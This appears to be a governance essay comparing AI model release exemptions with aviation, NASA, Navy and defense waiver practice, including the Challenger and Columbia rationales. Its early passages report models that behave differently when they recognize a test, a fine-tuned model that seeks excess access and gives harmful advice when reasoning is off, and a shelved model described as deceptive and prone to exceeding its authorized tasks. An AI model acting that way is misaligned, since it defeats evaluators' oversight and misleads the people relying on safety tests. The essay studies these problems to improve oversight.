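Even a perfect comparison of scores covers only what the benchmark measures. A new model may score the same as the old one on a test of hacking knowledge but also have access to a command line, so it can try an attack that the old model could only describe. Scores also miss differences in fine-tuning access. If customers can fine-tune the new model, some of them will use a version that the developer has not tested. Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when customers mean no harm, since earlier research cited by Kaplan found that benign training data can weaken a model's safety training. In his own experiment, a small open model refused 87% of harmful requests before he fine-tuned it on correct medical advice and 79% afterward. The test had only 35 requests, so he could not tell whether the drop was real.

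A model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, may also change while its scores stay the same. Kaplan fine-tuned another copy of the model on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. He then asked it questions that gave it a chance to seek more resources or access than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the acceptable answer almost exactly as often as the copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. A developer that compared the two copies only in their default setting would have called them equivalent and missed how differently the model behaves for customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

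Kaplan's results show that a similarity claim should cover every setting that customers can choose. He tested two small models and caused the change deliberately, so we can't infer from his results how often this happens in commercial products.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaplan cites a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. This is a particular problem for similarity claims. Many flaws in a test affect both models equally and cancel out in the comparison, but if the new model is better at recognizing tests, it can look safer than the old one without being safer.

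The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. According to Kaplan's review, one team trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, while another found that reasoning models' behavior changed little when they remarked that they were being tested. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how much each of his questions looked like a test, and the most test-like questions showed no less change than the others. A developer could have the questions it gives to the new model and the one already assessed rated in the same way, and report how often each model mentions being tested. If the new model mentions it much more often, equal scores on behavioral tests are weak evidence that it is as safe.

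The Code's third condition for a similar model is broad enough to cover tools, fine-tuning and propensities. Its weakness is the word "known", because a developer that never tests its model with reasoning switched off will know of no difference in that mode. The clause about other reasonable grounds helps only if somebody has reason to suspect a difference.

### The airliner that was similar enough

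Aviation regulators have long dealt with such claims. When a design does not literally comply with a rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can find that it has an "equivalent level of safety" because other features make up for the difference. The manufacturer can also seek an exemption, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX 7. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that the FAA uses both when the wording of a rule does not fit a design. In June 2026, the agency proposed writing frequently granted exemptions into the rules so that fewer projects would need individual relief. It expects safety to stay the same or improve.

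For an equivalence finding, the manufacturer compares its design with the level of safety that the rule provides. Under the changed-product rule, it starts from an aircraft that the FAA has already approved. The change and any area it affects must meet the latest standards unless an exception applies, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026). Exceptions cover changes that are not significant, areas that the change does not affect, and cases where the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. The US Department of Transportation explained in its notice of the rule that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more aircraft with multiple changes to old ones.

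The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending the approval it had first given the 737 in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led to the design of MCAS, software meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, and it became a hazard itself. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard, according to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet's anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019).

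After the second crash, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. It found that the process had worked for individual changes but had not adequately dealt with their cumulative effects, how systems worked together or how pilots would respond.

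For example, Boeing had not changed the sensors that measure angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from the previous 737, and none of its other changes affected them, so they fell outside the review. But MCAS relied on them, and both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between MCAS and the sensors. JATR's members recommended that regulators examine areas "affecting a change" as well as those that a change affects. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by leaving an old misuse filter out of the comparison because the filter hasn't changed, even though a new feature relies on it to catch requests it wasn't designed to catch.

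JATR also found that Boeing had carried over old assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading as they had in earlier aircraft, and it did not formally validate this for the MAX, although MCAS made the assumption wrong under certain conditions. Boeing also expected a pilot to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In that time the stabilizer would move little more than one degree, which should have been easy to overcome. JATR found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and research on airline pilots had found much longer reaction times.

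The similarity argument also assumed that MAX pilots had already flown the older 737. Boeing argued for exceptions from some newer standards partly because differences between the MAX and its predecessor could confuse pilots. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

The MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, and an independent FAA board evaluated the redesign of MCAS. Reform of the rule has been slower. AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal* notes that Congress passed a law in 2020 that tightened oversight of the certification work the FAA delegates. In April 2024, the FAA set up a committee to consider the law's section on changed products. The FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) shows that the committee was still working on recommendations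 in July 2026, more than seven years after the second crash.

### When comparisons form a chain

MCAS also shows what can happen when one comparison rests on another. Boeing's engineers did not regard the system as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. For the MAX, Boeing analyzed the effects of failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which, like the tanker version, covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the safety assessment after Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case. Each step may have looked small to the people taking it, but JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later versions, including the one that carried passengers.

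The same thing can happen with models. A developer fully assesses model A, shows that B resembles A, and then shows that C resembles B. If each comparison allows a gain of up to 2 points, C may be 4 points above A, and A's tenth successor may be 20 points above it. Each gain may be too small to notice. Suppose that A's true score on the 400-question benchmark is 62% and each version's true score is one point higher than the last. A standard significance test with independent samples would detect a one-point gain about one time in eleven. The tenth successor would be ten points better than A, and a direct comparison with A would detect that gain about nine times in ten.

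Differences that do not appear in scores can also add up. B may add web access, and C may then add memory that lasts between conversations. Each change may be harmless compared with the previous model, but the combination in C may be risky, and nobody has assessed it.

The EU Code is unclear about whether such chains are allowed. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the clause on lost status refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This suggests that B cannot be a reference for C, because B skipped some parts. But the Code waives outside testing for a similar model, so a developer could argue that B qualifies because it did everything required of it. On that reading, if A was released before July 2025, the Code would not have required outside testing of any of the three models. If A later lost its status, the developer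 could also argue that the six months for C begin only when B loses its status too.

The AI Office could close this gap by requiring developers to compare each new model with one that has completed the full assessment without relying on similarity to another model. This would add little work for developers. If A, B and C all took the same benchmark, the developer already has the results it needs to compare C with A directly. The developer would also have to list every difference between C and A, including those it had dismissed as minor at an earlier step. When a new benchmark replaces the old one, the developer would have to run it on A too, so it would need to keep a working copy of A for as long as any later model depends on it.

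## How a request for relief is made and who decides it

If a requirement applies to a model and no earlier assessment covers the model, the developer must either meet the requirement or get relief from it. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether to grant that relief, whereas a NASA project must ask the office that set the requirement. NASA's directives specify what the project must send and who must sign.

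The general rules are in NASA's *NID 7120 148*, part of the agency's requirements for managing space flight projects. A project must comply with every requirement that a higher level imposes on it unless it formally obtains relief. NASA expects projects to tailor their requirements because no two missions are alike, so it does not treat a request as a failure. The directive was set to expire on December 9, 2025, but the underlying requirements stayed in use. NASA's *Project Management for Space Flight Systems* (2025), which took effect two weeks later at the agency's Ames Research Center, lists who at the center may approve changes to those requirements.

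### From matrix to signature

A project normally asks for relief in a compliance matrix, a table with a row for each requirement. Each row lists the office responsible for the requirement and whether that office has delegated decisions about relief. The project enters what it intends to do, and the responsible officials sign. NASA's *SWE-121* explains that, for software, an approved matrix counts as the request for relief, so a project does not need a separate form for each requirement it wants to change. The project must then write the altered requirements into the plans its engineers use.

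If a project finds that a requirement does not apply, it can't drop that row until someone to whom the requirement's owner has delegated oversight approves the finding. The approval goes into the project's records. In an earlier edition of its software handbook, NASA also told reviewers to check how the project had classified its software, since the classification determines which rows apply. Under such a system, xAI would have needed a second person to approve its view that its honesty limit did not cover a coding model.

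Projects at Ames must identify all proposed tailoring by an early review of the system's requirements. The case for each item must cover the engineering analysis, the alternatives, the effects on cost, schedule and performance, and the remaining risk. If a later change to the project plan affects an approved item, the project must get approval again.

A project needs a deviation if it asks for relief before the requirement is under formal control, and a waiver if it asks afterward. Suppose a spacecraft must have two independent shutoff valves. A team that asks to use one valve while it is still drawing up its specifications needs a deviation. If it asks when the fuel system is half built, it needs a waiver, and it may have to undo work if the request is refused. For this reason, NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), the agency's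 standard for relief from many of its safety requirements, tells projects to ask as early as practical. An AI developer that decides in release week to skip an outside test is in effect making a very late waiver request.

The standard, which NASA amended in 2021, includes a form for these requests. Among other things, the requester must give:

- the exact text of the requirement and the exact text that will replace it, including who will do what and what evidence will show that they did it;
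- how long the project needs the relief, for instance until launch or until a particular month;
- whether the relief covers one item or a whole fleet of the same design;
- who could be harmed, with separate answers for the public, NASA staff and contractors;
- how much the risk changes, as a quantity with supporting analysis, or why it does not change;
- what will reduce the added risk, and how much of it will remain.

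The replacement text is perhaps the most valuable item, because the NASA project must meet it in place of the original requirement. When a developer simply skips a test, no other obligation replaces it, but here an auditor can check whether the project met the new requirement.

Technical experts and managers then mark whether they concur or reject, and the file must include every concern they raise. NASA's head of safety and mission assurance, or a delegate, approves the request, confirming that it is complete, that the right people have reviewed it and that it is in NASA's interests. A manager must separately accept the risk, which the safety official's approval does not do. That manager has to be senior to the person who made the request and normally at least equal in rank to the safety official. The request needs both signatures, so either of them can stop it.

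Under the general rules, the organization that set a requirement decides whether to grant relief from it, unless it has formally delegated that power. It must also get the agreement of other organizations that helped set the requirement and still have a substantive interest in it. NASA's *Waiver Process*, an older slide presentation, notes that this depends on being able to trace each requirement to its source. The requester has to inform the next level of management, which makes it harder for a project to arrange relief privately with a sympathetic reviewer.

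The head of safety at headquarters must personally decide on relief from the rules for spacecraft that carry people, launches of radioactive material and orbital debris. The same applies if somebody files a dissent against a request, or if the relief would benefit the official who would otherwise decide. Headquarters receives a copy of every locally decided request, including those turned down, within 10 days of the final risk acceptance.

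Approved requests become part of the project's retrievable records. NASA cites a project whose staff kept returning to the same technical questions because they had not written down the reasons for earlier decisions. Keeping these records also matters for safety, because later missions reuse software, sometimes in a more critical role. NASA told its reviewers to consider those missions before granting relief. AI developers also build new models on old ones, so the people who most need to know about an exemption may be those working on a later model.

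### Someone outside the project

Sending a request to the requirement's owner does little good if the owner and the requester report to the same manager. NASA's shuttle program had this problem before it lost Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the program controlled the schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and all waivers to them. Programs also bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the people who checked a program depended on it for funding. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the program and headquarters at critical points in the safety process, and had to independently assess his own activities.

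The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would maintain the technical standards, be the only body able to grant waivers to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA's version covers more programs but is less independent. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which dates from the system's first years, the agency applied the idea to all its space flight programs and set up three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. A technical authority is a named person with powers formally delegated from the head of NASA. The project does not pay this person, and the project manager does not sign their performance appraisal. The system rests on the principle that "an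 individual cannot grade his or her own work". The technical authority's decision on a project's request for relief from one of its requirements is binding. The manager can accept the decision, withdraw the request or appeal, if necessary to the head of the agency.

A project keeps control over requirements it set for itself. The FAQs give the example of a pressure tank. If NASA requires a certain safety factor and the project chooses a higher one, the project can later give up the extra margin without asking, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go below NASA's figure. This seems sensible, since projects would have less reason to add margin if they needed permission to remove it.

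Other compromises are harder to defend. NASA's center directors hold delegated technical authority and also allocate staff and money to the projects they help check. NASA's current rules require the project manager to agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority. If the manager and the authority disagree about a technical action, the manager may go ahead "at risk" while the appeal continues, as long as the next level up is told. That permission is hard to reconcile with a binding refusal.

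It is hard to judge how well the system has worked, because nobody knows which requests NASA would have granted without it. Its independence is evidently not secure. In February 2026, NASA reported that its outside safety panel had named technical authority among the connected factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. The panel also stressed that technical authority must stay strong and independent as commercial companies take on more of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

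### The submarine program that rarely granted waivers

The Columbia board presented the US Navy's SUBSAFE program as a model. The Navy created the program two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, to ensure that submarines keep water out and can recover if they start to flood. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could maneuver until it had been recertified.

Under SUBSAFE, a program manager who wants to tailor a requirement needs approval from both the body with final authority over the technical requirements and the body that verifies compliance. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the manager chooses among options that the technical authority has already found acceptable. The manager still controls the budget and schedule but cannot save money or time by choosing an unsafe design. The Columbia Accident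 Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers, while NASA's requirements were just as clearly documented but "more easily waived".

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The approval rule does not account for all of the improvement, because submarines and their crews' training also changed a great deal over those decades.

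The board also described SUBSAFE's requirements as achievable, which may explain the small number of waivers as much as the approvers' strictness does. The program covers a limited set of systems, and engineers understand the physics of those systems well. An official can easily refuse a waiver when the project has a realistic way to comply. AI developers, however, write requirements for abilities they can barely measure and safeguards they haven't built. If a developer copied the Navy's approval rule but kept requirements that no team could meet, its approvers would soon have to choose between stopping all work and approving every waiver.

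### Larger risks, more senior signatures

The US Defense Department decides who must sign off on a risk based on its size. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), assigns each hazard a severity category and a probability level, which together determine the risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
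| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. Accepting a Serious risk requires the signature of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and accepting a High risk requires the signature of the acquisition executive for the whole service, such as the Army. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree.

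In an invented example, the Army is buying a catapult that launches drones, and a faulty switch could fire it while a soldier is standing in front. This could kill the soldier, so the hazard is Catastrophic. Engineers estimate that it will happen to one catapult in 200 over its working life. The standard's suggested numerical scale classes a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as Occasional. The risk is therefore High, and the program manager would have to take it to the Army's acquisition executive.

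The team adds a gate that cuts the power whenever the gate is open, and the estimated chance falls to 1 in 2,000. The hazard is now rated Remote and the risk Serious, so a program executive officer can accept it if the soldiers' representative agrees. The program manager could accept the risk alone only if the team reduced the chance to below one in a million.

If the Army buys 500 catapults, the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is about 22%, assuming that the faults are independent. The manager's boss might therefore be too reassured by seeing only "Remote". The standard describes each probability level for both a single item and a whole fleet, and a careful official would want both.

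The steps between levels also give a team in a hurry good reason to settle on a lower estimate of the risk. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 900 goes to the top of the service, while one at 1 in 1,100 does not, although no engineer could reliably tell them apart. This is an argument for having someone else check the estimate, as NASA does by having its safety authority review the requester's account of the risk first.

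An AI developer could easily define severity in this way, but it would struggle with probability. Nobody has a failure rate for a new model's misuse filter under attack by a determined group. The Defense Department had the same problem with ordinary software. According to its standard, past data cannot give the probability that a single software function will fail, so for software the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. A function that could kill someone and acts autonomously, with no chance for anyone to step in, belongs in the top class and needs the most thorough analysis and testing.

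If a program skips that work, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager must then either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal request to accept a High risk. AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged, so that skipping a test is no longer the easiest way to avoid a safeguard. If a team skipped a test for a dangerous capability, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and anyone who wanted to release it without the corresponding safeguards would have to ask the most senior approver.

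The requirement that users concur is harder to apply to AI. NASA has a similar rule for risks to human safety, under which the people who will take the risk, or their representative, must formally consent. An astronaut can consent, but if an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never used the model. On NASA's form, an official accepts risks to the public on behalf of the US government, which is at least accountable to voters. A company's chief executive has no such mandate. The nearest substitutes for that official are a regulator or trustees with a duty to the public.

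### Who signs at an AI developer

The frameworks of the three largest American developers give the decision to the following people.

| Developer | Who reviews the case | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each Risk Report | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the decision depends on a marginal risk argument |
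| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee | The board, which can reverse the decision |
| Google | Internal safety and governance staff | The responsible internal governance body | No body outside management has a required vote |

Anthropic's rule for marginal risk is the closest of these to the Defense Department's system. Arguments about marginal risk are particularly tempting, and the rule sends them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect members of Anthropic's board. The trustees gain least from accepting such an argument because they have no financial stake in the company. However, the rule depends on somebody admitting that the argument was decisive, and the two officials who would otherwise make the final decision could easily say that the other arguments were enough.

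At OpenAI, the same people decide on High and Critical models, so a more dangerous model does not require a more senior approver. Under the Defense Department's approach, a Critical model would need a signature that a High model does not, most obviously the board's.

Google says the least about who decides. The February 2025 version of its framework named several internal councils that might approve a response when a model reached a warning threshold, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. An outsider can't tell from the framework which body would consider a given exemption, or whether any member could block it.

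Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, like OpenAI's, contain no formal waiver procedure, and waivers are not among the common elements that METR found in its comparison of twelve developers' frameworks. There is no form, no named owner of each requirement and no rule about who must be told. A team that cannot meet a requirement therefore argues that the release as a whole is safe enough, and the unmet requirement gets no separate decision. If leadership refuses, there is probably no separate record of the refusal. NASA can count the requests it rejected and see which requirements projects most often ask to be excused from. An AI developer would have to reconstruct this from old emails and release papers.

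The lack of an owner is a bigger problem than the missing form. OpenAI's leadership controls the rules, risk acceptance and releases, powers that the Columbia board wanted NASA to separate. Anthropic divides them a little more, but it doesn't separate interpreting the policy from approving releases.

Employees who disagree with an exemption have some protection. OpenAI's framework lets staff report suspected violations, and in October 2024 Anthropic's policy introduced anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned that officer. But an exemption approved by the right person is not a violation, so an employee who objects to one has no violation to report. At NASA, a team member can formally dissent from a decision even if it broke no rule. NASA requires the dissent to go to at least two levels of management above the original decision.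 The dissenter gets a documented answer and can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

### A model that OpenAI held back

A developer can decide against a release without using any of these procedures. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

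This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety requirements can change a decision. The company gave up the planned release of a finished model because of its own tests. It explained the decision publicly, which made it harder to release the same model quietly a few weeks later. OpenAI said in a November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case reveals less about who has the power to refuse. The public account does not show whether the product team asked for an exemption, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the release, or whether leadership would have accepted a somewhat smaller shortfall. OpenAI also gave up little by refusing, since it had a successor ready within about two months. The case does not show what OpenAI would do if it had no successor, a competitor had just released something better and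 the chief executive wanted to go ahead, which is when an independent approver matters most.

### Do independent approvers know enough, and are they too slow?

Developers could reasonably object that an approver outside the project will not understand the model, and evidence from NASA partly supports them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle safety staff could either rubber-stamp the program's engineering or argue against it in a committee where the other side "almost always has more information". Safety staff attended the important meetings during Columbia's last flight but were largely silent. An AI developer that gave a veto to a lawyer and two part-time advisers would probably get just as little scrutiny from them.

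But those safety staff weren't independent either, because they lacked their own funding and means of analysis. The board proposed giving them both. Its example of an approver with enough knowledge was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It had about 2,200 technical staff, ran its own laboratories and followed each launch from the design requirements to the review after the flight. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the maturity of the rockets, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the checking.

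NASA tries to solve the problem by putting technical authorities on the project's control boards and involving them in its daily work, so they should already know about an issue before a request for relief arrives. The engineering authority must also consult the relevant specialists and cannot simply offer a personal opinion. But someone who spends years with a project may come to share the project team's view of it. The accident investigation board had the same worry about inspectors who worked inside the shuttle organization.

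For an AI developer, the most practical choice may be a senior safety researcher who follows the model throughout training, has staff and computing power that the product team can't cut, and reports to the board. Separate funding would achieve less than it does at NASA, because employees of AI companies often own shares, and a technical authority who owns shares could profit from the release under review. The company could pay this person in cash rather than shares, or it could give the final say on the largest risks to people with no financial stake, as Anthropic does for marginal risk.

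The complaint about delay is easier to answer, because NASA leaves most requests to local safety officials to avoid excessive bureaucracy. The safety head personally decides only requests on a short list of subjects. A matrix lets a project settle many small changes at once, and a center can request one generic waiver to cover several small software projects. If an urgent problem comes up during an operation and the usual officials are unavailable, the senior safety official and the senior manager on site can sign a waiver limited to that operation and a fixed period. The usual officials must review the waiver as soon as possible, and the paperwork is due within three business days.

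A developer could copy most of this. The emergency procedure would suit a security team that has to turn off a monitoring tool for an hour to repair it, but not a product launch, which is rarely urgent in the same way.

The NASA practice that AI developers should be most reluctant to borrow is letting a manager proceed at risk during a dispute. This saves time when the work can be undone. A NASA manager who orders a part before the appeal is over may waste the money, but NASA can still decide not to fly the part. An AI developer could likewise continue low-risk preparations for a release, or perhaps a small trial with trusted testers, while its board considers an objection. But it cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and an attacker who has had two weeks with an underprotected model keeps whatever the model helped to make.

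## What the written rationale must show, and how rationales failed

An approver outside the project depends heavily on the rationale, the written argument that the risk is acceptable even though the requirement is not met. NASA had rationales for flying with each of the two flaws that destroyed its space shuttles. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for a patrol aircraft that caught fire in flight. Investigators later identified the steps where each argument failed.

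### Challenger: a missing backup that managers still relied on

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Under a 1977 NASA requirement, most shuttle systems had to survive one failure and still bring the crew home. In a test that year, pressure bent the joint open instead of closed, so the second ring might not seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced NASA's response in 1986.

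NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted in 1982 that the second ring stopped being a reliable backup partway through ignition. On December 17 it reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The joint no longer met the 1977 requirement, so the program needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. One official involved in the review said NASA had approved the waiver so that the launch could go ahead, though Weeks denied that the two were connected.

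Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the supporting rationale. He cited tests of the joint, test firings of the motor and the good record of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a similar joint and only one O-ring. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from its ring, whereas the shuttle had only putty in front of the first ring. McIntosh also argued that the joint would not open far enough to unseat the second ring, so his case for flying without a backup relied partly on the backup working.

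The managers who approved the waiver made the same assumption. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle program at the time, told the commission he had believed "there really would be redundancy most of the time". They waived a requirement that they thought the joint still usually met, so nobody had to show convincingly that one ring was enough.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but gas damaged one on the second flight, in 1981. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight based on that margin of about 5%.

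Officials later claimed a "safety factor of three", because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

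In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol's 18-page briefing for the next flight concluded that cold made such leaks more likely but that the condition was acceptable. When the analysis reached headquarters, it was one page long and did not mention temperature. It gave "redundancy" as a reason to accept the risk, although NASA had officially concluded two years earlier that it could not count on the second ring.

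That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

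His reason was at least specific. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At the old pressure, the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad seal. At the new, higher pressure, the putty would give way, so a joint that passed the check had a working first ring. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them. As technicians raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew the check could cause this damage.

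Even the constraint disappeared from the records before the last flight. In December 1985, Marshall wanted to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, asked for the O-ring problem to be closed while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy later called an error.

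On the night of January 27, Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying Challenger's launch because of the cold. Their bench tests had shown that at 50°F a squeezed ring did not spring back within ten minutes, but a joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. But they could not prove the launch would fail, and the earlier rationales had made flying the default. NASA launched the next morning with the joint at 31°F, and all seven crew members died.

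### Columbia: a requirement that became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. NASA's specifications allowed no debris to come off the critical part of the tank, but debris damaged the shuttle starting with its first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA gradually stopped treating foam loss as a threat to the crew and came to treat it as damage to repair between flights.

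In 1992, a large piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the front of the space shuttle's external tank. One NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project said the foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". These claims differ, because accepting a risk means acknowledging that it exists. NASA also defined an accepted risk as one arising from circumstances unlikely to recur, but foam came off on most flights.

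On October 7, 2002, a piece of the same ramp hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had given that status to every earlier ramp loss it noticed. This time managers assigned an "action" instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

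Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the "Rationale for Flight" on October 31. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no new concerns (and no added risk)".

| Argument on the slide | Problem |
|---|---|
| The design and the way workers made the ramp had not changed over many flights. | This was false, because the ramp design had changed. |
| Foam had not caused serious damage to the shuttle in 112 flights. | The argument relied on past luck and gave no reason why foam could not cause serious damage. |
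| Workers with more than 20 years' experience had made the ramps. | Equally experienced workers had made the ramp that had just shed foam. |
| The chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. | As the board noted, it was therefore just as high as before. |

NASA's headquarters safety office added an estimate that foam had a 99% chance of staying on. The office based this on 61 flights, leaving out three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It also averaged in the right ramp, where no one had ever seen foam loss, and counted flights without usable pictures as having no loss. The board found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%. That count includes Columbia's last flight and two losses that NASA had missed. With only the four losses known in October 2002, the estimated loss rate would have been roughly 6%, still several times the 1% implied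 by the office's estimate.

NASA launched Columbia on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left ramp struck the left wing. Managers who had accepted the October rationale treated the strike as a maintenance concern and declined to request pictures of the wing from orbit. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft presumed safe

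On September 2, 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air in a bay next to a fuel tank. This danger had been present for decades.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers of this kind. But Haddon-Cave found that the work became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly. The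 analysts had recorded the hazard in the bay where the fire probably started but had misjudged how serious it was.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. It is hard to be that certain in hindsight, since the ministry would also have had to act on the finding. But the presumption of safety clearly damaged the work. OpenAI wants to move toward safety cases for training runs, and a team that assumes from the start that its model is safe could make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for danger.

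### Why each acceptance made the next one easier

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. Engineers find a departure from the design, analyze it, and conclude that it is tolerable. The next flight succeeds, and the departure now seems normal. When a slightly larger one appears, they compare it with the last one instead of with the original design. Vaughan claimed that people at NASA mostly followed the rules as they did this. If so, more rules of the same kind would not have helped much.

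Feynman found that NASA had similarly loosened its certification rule for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule let parts fly for half as long as two samples had run successfully in tests. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time after which anyone had found a crack. It then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely. Feynman allowed that the cracks might have grown slowly enough to be safe, but NASA had given up the original safety margin.

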